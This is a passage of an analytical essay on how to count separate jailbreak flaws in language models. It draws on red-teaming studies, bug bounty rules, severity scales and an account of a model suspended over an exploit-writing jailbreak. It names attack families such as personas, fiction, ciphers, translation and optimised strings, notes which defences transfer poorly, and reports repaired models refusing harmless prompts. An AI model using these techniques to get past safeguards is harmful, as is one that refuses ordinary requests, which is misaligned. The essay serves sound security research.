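Other studies have found much less transfer. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to attack Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama to resist the attacks. The attacking model started with no example jailbreaks and learned by trial and error, receiving a reward only if Llama's answer was both harmful and faithful to the original request. It settled on devices such as personas and fictional settings.

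They then tested the repaired Llama on five attacks it hadn't trained on, using two sets of 100 harmful requests. They scored responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The same formula gives a comparable measure of transfer, although these scores aren't success rates.

| Attack tested | First set of requests | Second set of requests |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
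| PAP (uses techniques of persuasion) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| TAP (searches a tree of rewritten prompts) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| PAIR | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.13 | −1.88 |

None of these would count as closed at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. A second and third round of attack and repair raised the average cut in the score from 43% to 76%, so the developer could have closed more by continuing. The number of rounds is therefore another choice in the test, because two jailbreaks may look separate after one round and identical after three.

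The translation attack was weak to begin with, so a rise in its score from 0.040 before the repair to 0.115 after it produced a large negative figure. Llama refused 92% of the translated requests before the repair and 77% after. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to a slight weakening of the model's safety in other languages during training. Software fixes can introduce bugs too, but a developer has no way to confine retraining to one part of a model's behaviour.

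Markasserithodi and colleagues also repeated the procedure with PAIR's attacks in place of the discovered ones. The resulting repair worked well against PAIR but much less well against AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, and its average cut was 29%, compared with 43% for the original repair. The result for TAP is surprising because TAP and PAIR both refine their prompts using the target's answers. Someone sorting attacks by how they search for a prompt would group the two together, but the repair criterion gives a reason to separate them.

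*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) also found that how well a repair transfers depends on which attacks it was trained on. Its defence learned to recognise the basic operations that jailbreaks perform on a request. Training on operations from the attacks ReNeLLM and CodeAttack gave good protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks, while training on operations from PAIR and FlipAttack gave less. The range of examples may matter more than their number. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that covering more attack skills, not just adding more data, was key to resisting new attacks.

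The *CHASE* repair also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The repaired Llama refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Obidov and colleagues found that the unrepaired model refused under 8% of those 250. When the prompts involved a game or a story, the repaired model answered just 8%. So some of the transfer between attacks that use fiction came from making the model more likely to refuse fiction in general. A developer who could not accept these refusals would have to repair the attacks more narrowly, and might then need more than one repair.

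### Repairs that only recognise their training data

A classifier can appear to close a new attack because the attack resembles its training data, even if the classifier has learned nothing about why the attack works.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read. The classifier was 100% accurate when its test prompts came from the same pool as its training prompts. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Many prompts in the pool shared templates, so the first test mostly measured whether the classifier could recognise those templates.

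Fomin (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained classifiers on the activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and tested them on a dataset excluded from training. Ordinary testing had overstated, by 8 to 16.5 percentage points, their ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

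A classifier trained on one report may stop another merely by recognising a template they share, and a reviewer will then wrongly merge the two, making the count too low. The classifier may also miss a report that exploits the same flaw but comes from a different source, and the reviewer will then wrongly split the two, making the count too high.

Some defences do well in held-out tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studied attacks that trick a model into revealing its hidden instructions. Its detector, trained on all but one family of attack at a time, caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. Perhaps this is because the attacks all ask for the same thing, while jailbreaks can ask for almost anything. But differences in topic may not be the main obstacle to generalising. For models that accept images, Wei and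 colleagues built their defence from one category of harmful request and tested it on four others. It worked almost as well as their standard version, with average success rates within 1.8 percentage points.

Tests that leave out one attack family also can't fill in a table of transfers between pairs. They show that a fix built from all the remaining families closes the missing one, but not which of those families was responsible.

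### The choice of repair

The main objection to the repair criterion is that the count depends on which repair the developer chooses. A filter that looks for R3's cipher will miss R4's, so the two reports need two repairs. A classifier that has learned to flag encoded text in general will stop both. Retraining the whole model might stop R1 and R5 as well, which would reduce the count for the same reports from several flaws to perhaps one.

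In *Rapid Response*, pattern filters and guard fine-tuning both cut the success rate of the original jailbreak strategies by a factor of more than 15 after a single example. On unseen variants, the filters were considerably less effective, while the fine-tuned guard held up much better. A developer who relied on filters would therefore have more reason to count the variants as new flaws than one who fine-tuned a guard.

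Defenders of the criterion can reply that software has the same problem. A supplier can fix one buffer overflow by adding a length check, or prevent nearly all of them by rewriting the program in a memory-safe language. CVE still doesn't treat every overflow as one vulnerability, because the test is whether a supplier could fix one bug alone. The current rules also treat the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" as a matter of judgment. If it's unclear whether two issues are independently fixable, they should share an identifier, which CVE can split later.

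This reply is fair but limited, because in software a narrow fix usually corresponds to a particular mistake in the code. The narrowest repair for a jailbreak is a filter that blocks one exact prompt, and counting by that repair would make every rewording a new flaw. The broadest is to make the model refuse everything, which would leave only one flaw, and we learn nothing about the model from either count.

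The evidence suggests that a repair should count only if it still works after attackers have reworded the jailbreak or searched for new versions, which excludes filters for a single prompt. It should also leave false refusals roughly unchanged, which excludes blanket refusal, and do better than a repair built from plain harmful requests. Among the repairs that pass, a developer can follow CVE and use the narrowest. Some room for choice will remain, so anyone who publishes a count should state which repair and transfer threshold they used.

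The test takes little time. With 30 examples, AttentionSwitch took about a minute to train on average. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model or compare its activations, but they can still apply the repair criterion by putting a classifier in front of the model, as Peng and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The results only show which attacks the classifier can tell apart, though, and the developer might be able to close several of them with one change to the model.

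### The six reports

If the developer uses narrow repairs that meet these limits, and each repair blocks the technique it targets, the six reports contain three flaws: {R1, R2, R6}, {R3, R4} and {R5}.

R1 and R2 use the same persona, so one repair should close both. The *CHASE* result on translated attacks is a reason to check this, especially if R2 is in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. If R2 still works after the repair, it needs its own, and the count rises to four.

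R3 and R4 are grouped together because a repair that covers encoded requests in general can block both ciphers. The results for unseen variants in *Rapid Response* make this plausible. A filter for R3's cipher alone doesn't count as a repair, because an attacker could avoid it by switching to another cipher.

R5's grouping is the least certain. On Vicuna and Gemma, AttentionSwitch showed high transfer between human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings in both directions, which would put R5 with R1. But training on optimised strings did no better against human-written jailbreaks than training on plain requests, so the case for merging R5 with R1 is weak. Blocking the persona also offers no obvious protection against a meaningless string.

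R6 fits either of the first two groups, since repairing either the persona or the cipher closes it. It goes with R1 because R1 was reported first.

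## Same gain to the attacker: bounties, universal jailbreaks and severity scores

All six reports got the model to answer the same request, so a reviewer who counts by what the attacker gains will count one flaw. Under this gain criterion, the reviewer doesn't have to compare prompts, inspect activations or test repairs.

Developers and bounty programs use a similar criterion, because the harm comes from what the model produces. In June 2026, a disagreement about how much one jailbreak helped attackers kept Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

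### What bounty programs pay for

Developers pay most for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for them in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. Anthropic (2025) defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past Claude's safety measures across many topics. The 2025 program was open only to invited researchers and sought universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

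OpenAI uses a fixed list of questions instead. To win the top reward in its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), a researcher needed one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

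The number of questions on the list affects which jailbreaks count as universal. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of success on each question, independently of the others. It has a 33% chance of succeeding on all the questions in a five-question test and an 11% chance in a ten-question test. Real questions vary in difficulty and researchers can try again, so the actual effect may be smaller.

The 2025 rules also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts, which was $15,000 less than the prize for doing it with a single prompt. An attacker would get the same ten answers either way, so OpenAI can't have been paying for the answers alone. A single prompt that answers all ten is easier to reuse, and it may also point to a more general weakness.

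Most public bounty programs exclude jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it kept jailbreaks in its private campaigns. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a test that combines the attacker's gain with the repair criterion. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for software flaws and asks people to report them by email.

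Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in its AI assistant, but usually nothing for harmful content or for prompt injection that affects only the attacker. Microsoft refers people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot through the OpenAI model behind it may therefore get nothing from either company's public program.

Several exclusions depend on what attackers can already do without the model. In its criteria for AI bug reports, Google (2023) ruled out harmful uses that other tools already allow, including harmful answers already online. OpenAI's public program similarly excludes information that people can easily find with a search engine.

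0DIN is unusual in paying outsiders directly for jailbreaks of many companies' models. According to *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026), 0DIN has required since March 2026 that each jailbreak work in at least two categories of prohibited content, such as nerve agents and copyright violation, so one that works only for drug synthesis no longer qualifies.

### What happens to a second report

Bounty programs have rules for duplicates but rarely explain how to recognise one. Anthropic's rules for software flaws come closest: "Multiple vulnerabilities caused by one underlying issue will be awarded one bounty." Anthropic also pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce. These rules don't cover jailbreaks, whose underlying issue is much harder to establish.

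Under 0DIN's terms, updated in October 2026, anyone who submits a duplicate of medium or higher severity within seven days of the first report shares the bounty. For low-severity findings, the first reporter gets the full bounty, the second gets 50%, the third gets 20%, and later reporters share only the credit. The terms don't define a duplicate.

The missing definition can greatly affect how much 0DIN pays. If five people report versions of one persona and each report would earn $500 alone, 0DIN pays $850 in total when it treats them as duplicates and $2,500 when it doesn't. 0DIN's index of public disclosures has separate entries for the tactics "Forensic Training Scenario", "Forensic Field Guide" and "Forensic Court Blueprint Persona". A reviewer applying the technique criterion might well group these together.

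Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, the first eligible report of an issue earns the bounty. If a duplicate contains information that was new to Microsoft, the company may pay the person who submitted it a "differential". This is a sensible way to handle partial overlap, because the reviewer can pay for the new information without deciding whether the whole report is new.

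| Program | What a jailbreak must do | What happens to a second report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Work consistently across many topics | No rule in the announcement |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Unlock ten answers with one prompt | Only the first gets the full reward |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Unlock five answers with one prompt | Only the first gets the full reward |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Defeat a set biosafety challenge | No rule in the announcement |
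| Google, 2023 | Allow harm that other tools don't | No reward for known issues |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Affect the security of other users | The first is paid, with a possible extra for new information |
| 0DIN, 2026 | Work in two tested categories | Payment is shared or declines |

When OpenAI reserves the full reward for the first universal jailbreak, it doesn't need to know whether the next one is a duplicate. A researcher who passes the test a week later by exploiting a different flaw gets at most a discretionary award. This rule uses only the gain criterion, so by design it over-merges jailbreaks that exploit different flaws.

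The clearest wording on variants comes from a program unrelated to jailbreaks, run by the blockchain data company Dune. It typically treats a report as part of an earlier issue if the report "uses a similar technique with minor variations" or gets around an incomplete fix. A jailbreak bounty could adopt the same rule, but its reviewers would still have to decide which variations are minor.

Some programs also treat reports as duplicates because of a fix they haven't finished. Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for flaws in categories where it is investigating broad mitigations. This is convenient for the developer, but under CVE's rules, flaws that can be fixed independently would still count separately.

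### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. For defensive cybersecurity, it also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

An argument about what counts as a jailbreak began almost at once, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must bypass its core safeguards and meaningfully help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said some of the answers came from another model and the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

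Anthropic acknowledged that the method could get the model to continue after it had refused. Refusal training is a safeguard too, so someone studying the model might count this as a flaw. Anthropic could count zero jailbreaks because it made the attacker's gain part of the definition.

Amazon researchers had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and on Friday, June 12, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

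That day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers if it became the general standard.

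Three days later, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reported that Katie Moussouris thought the supposed jailbreak was just an ordinary three-word request. Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, said she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report.

Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists as attempting the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its newest models and had involved only routine defensive work.

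It nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted its controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's conclusion about gain is well supported, at least for the tasks in the report. Its description of the work as routine is harder to reconcile with its own list of what Fable 5 should refuse, where it classes exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the exploit demonstration was minor judged by gain, but it was a type of output the safeguards were supposed to stop.

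### Minor, narrow and universal

After the episode, Anthropic described three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unblocks only the probably harmless requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

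The number of minor jailbreaks depends partly on the width of the safety margin. When a developer blocks more harmless requests, there are more blocks to get around. If the developer narrows the margin, some of those jailbreaks stop being jailbreaks, because the model now answers the plain request. Fable 5 has a wide margin, so a long list of minor jailbreaks wouldn't show that it was less secure than earlier models.

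### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the "specific technique" in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That fix could be anything from very narrow to broad, depending on which variants count as the same technique.

On the narrowest reading, the technique is the set of prompts in the report, used on the same code. A filter that recognised those prompts could reach 99% while stopping almost nothing else. A broader reading would include any request to find and fix flaws in a codebase, which is close to Anthropic's description of the method. An even broader one would include every harmless-sounding programming task that leads the model to identify vulnerabilities.

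Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is some evidence that it blocks more than a few exact prompts. But Anthropic doesn't give the size of the increase, so we can't tell how much of the classifier's success comes from blocking ordinary programming work.

The figure also depends on which attempts the developer tests. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, of which 950 are close copies of a reported jailbreak and 50 are looser variants. If the classifier blocks 949 of the copies and 43 of the variants, it blocks 99.2% overall. An attacker who uses only the variants will still succeed 14% of the time.

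The retrained guard in *Rapid Response* was also weaker against variants than against new attacks using known strategies. The fraction of the original success rate that remained after retraining was 16 times larger for variants, though that experiment used older models and a different classifier. Anthropic gives only one figure and doesn't describe the cases behind it.

Even a 1% failure rate can matter to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic argues that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to be useful. It also monitors use of the model, which should make dozens of attempts riskier for the attacker.

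The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the old and new safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security already has a standard way to rate how bad a vulnerability is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each one a score from 0 to 10. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published an early draft of something similar for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

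- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of these scores determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The Amazon report would apparently get CJS-0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

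Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak revealed one very dangerous vulnerability in widely used software, nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known ones.

### One behaviour, two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and drops to CJS-0.

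Anthropic points out that the model behaves the same way in each case and that only the baseline has changed. A measure of severity can reasonably depend on the baseline, because a developer doesn't urgently need to stop a model from revealing what a free scanner already reveals.

But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify flaws by gain. If two jailbreaks counted as different flaws because one gave attackers something new and the other didn't, another company's release of a better scanner could turn them into the same flaw, even though the model and its safeguards hadn't changed. The number of flaws in a model would then depend on what other companies had released.

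### Breadth depends on what counts as one technique

To score breadth, a reviewer has to know which prompts use "the same technique". Anthropic doesn't give a rule for this.

Suppose the persona in R1 gets a model to help with two offensive tasks, and R2, a translation of R1, works for two others. If R1 and R2 count as one technique, that technique works for four tasks. If the translation counts as a separate technique, each technique works for only two tasks and gets a lower breadth score, even though an attacker with both prompts can do the same things either way.

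A reviewer can raise or lower the score by describing the technique more or less generally. Role play as a whole would score high on breadth and, because it is so well known, get the top score for discoverability. One exact persona that a trusted researcher has kept confidential might score low on both. Because the provisional level is a floor, a reviewer who starts with too general a description can't use discretion to lower the result at the end, and has to redefine the technique and score it again.

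Using the severity scale requires first settling the arguments about technique that the gain criterion was supposed to avoid. A workable rule might limit a technique to changes an ordinary user could make without further research. R1 and R2 would then count as one, since anybody can run a prompt through a translation program.

### How 0DIN scores a jailbreak

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* produces a score from 0 to 10:

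JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT (retargetability) is the share of subjects on which it works, and FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average quality of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

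The framework currently has five standard tests. Four check for dangerous detail in answers about methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent and anthrax, and one measures how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book the model reproduces word for word. A result must score 70% to qualify for a bounty submission, or 80% on the Harry Potter test. 0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too willing to break content policies.

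JEF measures something different from Anthropic's scale. A copy of a Harry Potter chapter gives an attacker almost no new capability, since any bookshop sells the book. But the test does show whether a technique can get past a safeguard, without producing anything dangerous. 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a JEF score doesn't fall when a new scanner or textbook appears, though it can change when 0DIN tests different models.

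Two jailbreaks can get the same score without exploiting the same flaw. Suppose a persona and a cipher each affect 60% of vendors and half of the models. The persona works on four of five subjects with an average quality of 60%, and the cipher works on three with an average quality of 80%, so both score 6.45. Conversely, R1 and R2 could get quite different scores if some models answer less well in R2's language, though most criteria would treat them as the same jailbreak.

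In explaining why 0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work in two categories, Eddings also infers a jailbreak's cause from how many categories it works in. He calls a jailbreak that works in only one a "tuning artifact" that probably exploits a narrow gap in one training decision, and says one that works in several exposes a structural weakness in the model's safety training.

This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but Eddings gives no experimental evidence for it. A jailbreak that exploits a general weakness in the model might still work only for drug synthesis, because the developer has a separate, stronger classifier for weapons. A combined attack such as R6 might work in several categories because its persona exploits one flaw and its cipher another. To find out whether a single flaw is responsible, someone would have to patch the model against the jailbreak in one category and see whether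 it still worked in the others.

### Criticism and revision since July

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, welcomed Anthropic's four axes as a starting point but warned against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, although the scores didn't measure whether anyone was exploiting a vulnerability or could reach it. The newsletter cites research in which choosing what to repair by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced deadlines tied to CVSS with a broader decision process.

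The newsletter's main complaint about jailbreaks is that the draft leaves out where the model is running. A technique that works on a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same technique on an agent that controls a company's servers. This is a strong objection to using one severity score everywhere, and another reason not to identify flaws by gain, since the attacker's gain can differ between the two cases even when the technique and the model are the same.

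Resilient Cyber also objects to letting AI companies maintain a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, so the recommendation isn't neutral. But the companies' conflict of interest is real, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to find that a jailbreak of its model gave attackers little.

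Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Scope raises the same difficulty as breadth, since a reviewer has to decide which prompts belong to a jailbreak before judging how much it covers.

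### Ranking reports and telling them apart

The basic objection to the gain criterion is that unrelated flaws can give an attacker the same result. R3's cipher and R5's optimised string might both get a model to write the same working malware, but a developer who therefore treats them as one flaw may fix one and leave the other unfixed.

A longer list of questions doesn't solve this. Suppose we count two jailbreaks as the same only if they unblock exactly the same questions on OpenAI's five-question test. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible results, including failure on every question, so we can never count more than 31 flaws, however many the model has. With ten questions the limit rises to 1,023, but it still depends only on the number of questions.

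The reply is that a developer with five hundred reports needs to know which to read first, and the attacker's gain is a good guide. If ten of the reports give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, the developer should start with those ten, whether they reveal ten flaws or two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly ranks whole models by how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, so a developer can see which two models need attention without counting flaws.

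This is a good defence of severity scores, and neither Anthropic nor 0DIN offers its scale as a way to count flaws. Sorting reports by gain also makes the other criteria less work to apply. Testing every pair among five hundred reports for a shared repair would take 124,750 comparisons, but a group of ten reports with the same gain would need only 45.

Some of the other 490 reports may involve serious flaws. A report shows only what its author asked the model to do, and a cautious researcher may have asked for something mild. If the same technique would also unblock something much worse, the flaw is more serious than its low score suggests. A developer should therefore try a report's technique on a standard set of harder requests before setting the report aside.

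## The view that jailbreaks are not separate flaws

All five criteria assume that a model contains separate flaws, and sceptics reject that assumption. When a program crashes, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it, but a language model that answers a harmful request has no such line. Its billions of numbers together determine which prompts it refuses and which it answers, and the boundary between the two is imperfect.

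On this view, a jailbreak is just a prompt on the wrong side of the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. Suppose an image classifier mislabels 400 of 10,000 test photographs. Its developer would report a 4% error rate without asking how many of the mistakes were duplicates. Sceptics think we should treat jailbreaks the same way and measure how often attacks succeed or how much they cost.

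Grouping the errors into regions doesn't obviously help. Suppose two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw if small changes can turn one into the other, with every version along the way still working. R1's persona and R3's cipher look far apart, but R6 combines them. If the jailbreak keeps working while someone gradually adds the cipher and then removes the persona the same way, R1 and R3 are in the same region. The number of regions also depends on how large a change counts as small.

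CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in 2022 that data shapes these models rather than a programmer's logic, which often makes their vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely. The sceptics go further and doubt that there are separate vulnerabilities to identify.

### One entry for every classifier

In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published a single note covering every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC called the problem a vulnerability in the algorithm and warned that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it. It said it knew of no specific practical solution.

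*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) works out how many CVE identifiers this problem would need. The relevant rule covers vulnerabilities that products inherit from a shared specification. If there is a secure way to use the specification, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one identifier would cover every affected system.

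The CVE Program still has this rule. If it applied to jailbreaks, and no language model could be made secure against them, the six reports would share one identifier with every jailbreak of every other model. But when it is unclear whether a secure way exists, the rule favours a separate identifier for each vulnerable product, so each model would have at least one.

Several of the researchers thought such problems might fit better as a category of weakness than as a single vulnerability. That would not settle whether two jailbreaks count as the same vulnerability, because a category can contain any number of vulnerabilities, as "buffer overflow" does.

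### Blaming the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input such as a search box. The database runs the commands as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

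NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model needs a CVE identifier:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It answers no to both in almost all cases, because it considers susceptibility to these attacks a property of machine learning systems in general. It allows one possible exception, for models whose training data an attacker has poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour, because the compromised model is then a discrete thing that people can track.

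The first answer is hard to accept for jailbreaks. Developers train language models, unlike databases, to refuse harmful requests, so a model that complies has failed at something it was meant to do. The second answer is also doubtful, since two role-play jailbreaks that often worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3 in tests by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. In any case, blaming the application doesn't reduce the number of flaws, because an application whose filter misses both ciphers and requests buried in long documents may still need two repairs.

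The CVE Program's AI working group takes a more cautious position. In October 2025, it presented a draft playbook to the program's board, emphasising that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models (CVE Board, 2025). The draft focuses on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files.

For example, CVE-2024-3303, listed in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a prompt injection that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a software development platform. The record names GitLab as the affected product and lists the vulnerable versions, so customers know when to upgrade. A chatbot jailbreak often has no equivalent, because it may put no other user's data at risk and there may be no version that fully fixes it.

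### Getting past an imperfect defence

Sceptics can find more direct support in CVE rule 4.1.6, which advises against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A classifier that screens prompts fits this description well, and refusal training arguably does too.

The rule allows exceptions. For example, a bypass can count if the defence is fundamentally ineffective or if its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Suppose a programming mistake makes a classifier read only the first thousand words of each prompt. An attacker who puts a harmful request after that point has found a specific vulnerability that the developer can fix. If the classifier reads everything but misjudges one persona in fifty, it is probably just imperfect.

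R3's cipher is a harder case. A classifier that can't read it may have an ordinary limitation or a specific gap that a decoder would close. To apply the exception, a reviewer has to decide whether the jailbreak reveals a specific flaw, which is what the sceptics dispute.

Rule 4.1.6 is also a recommendation, not a ban. Other CVE rules forbid organisations to decide whether to assign an identifier just because a technology is AI, and advise them to assign one if they can't decide clearly after a reasonable effort. The catalogue therefore doesn't exclude jailbreaks as such.

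### What another jailbreak reveals

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay on ICLR Blogposts, makes the sceptical case. It says the first jailbreaks exposed one security vulnerability, that changes to the input can defeat refusal. It asks researchers whether their next paper will uncover a new vulnerability or only exploit an existing one more effectively.

By this standard, another fictional scenario or encoding isn't worth a paper. Neither is a small change that gets an old attack past a patched safeguard, because, according to the essay, patches don't fix the underlying vulnerability. The essay cites the history of buffer overflows, where the important later work introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit or defend against them, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on individual attacks.

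This is good advice about research but a weaker argument about counting. An overflow in one more program may teach researchers nothing, but its developer still has to fix it. The essay also accepts that novel vulnerabilities exist, and gives interventions on a model's internal activations as an example. Its position is closer to the technique criterion than to the view that there is nothing to count.

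Its pessimism about repairs is more relevant to the sceptical view. According to the essay, systems have become more robust in practice, but attackers have broken all of them in some way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers made slow progress even on "toy" problems such as resisting tiny changes to an input, and argues that the situation is worse for language models.

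### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Companies' policies also seem to support the sceptics. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They found 168 disclosure policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of these with high agreement (0.816, where 1 is perfect), and one labelled the rest.

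The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of report.

| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
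| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 27% of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction. OpenAI gave a reason close to the sceptical view, that model safety issues aren't standalone vulnerabilities that a developer can fix directly. Google said that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible.

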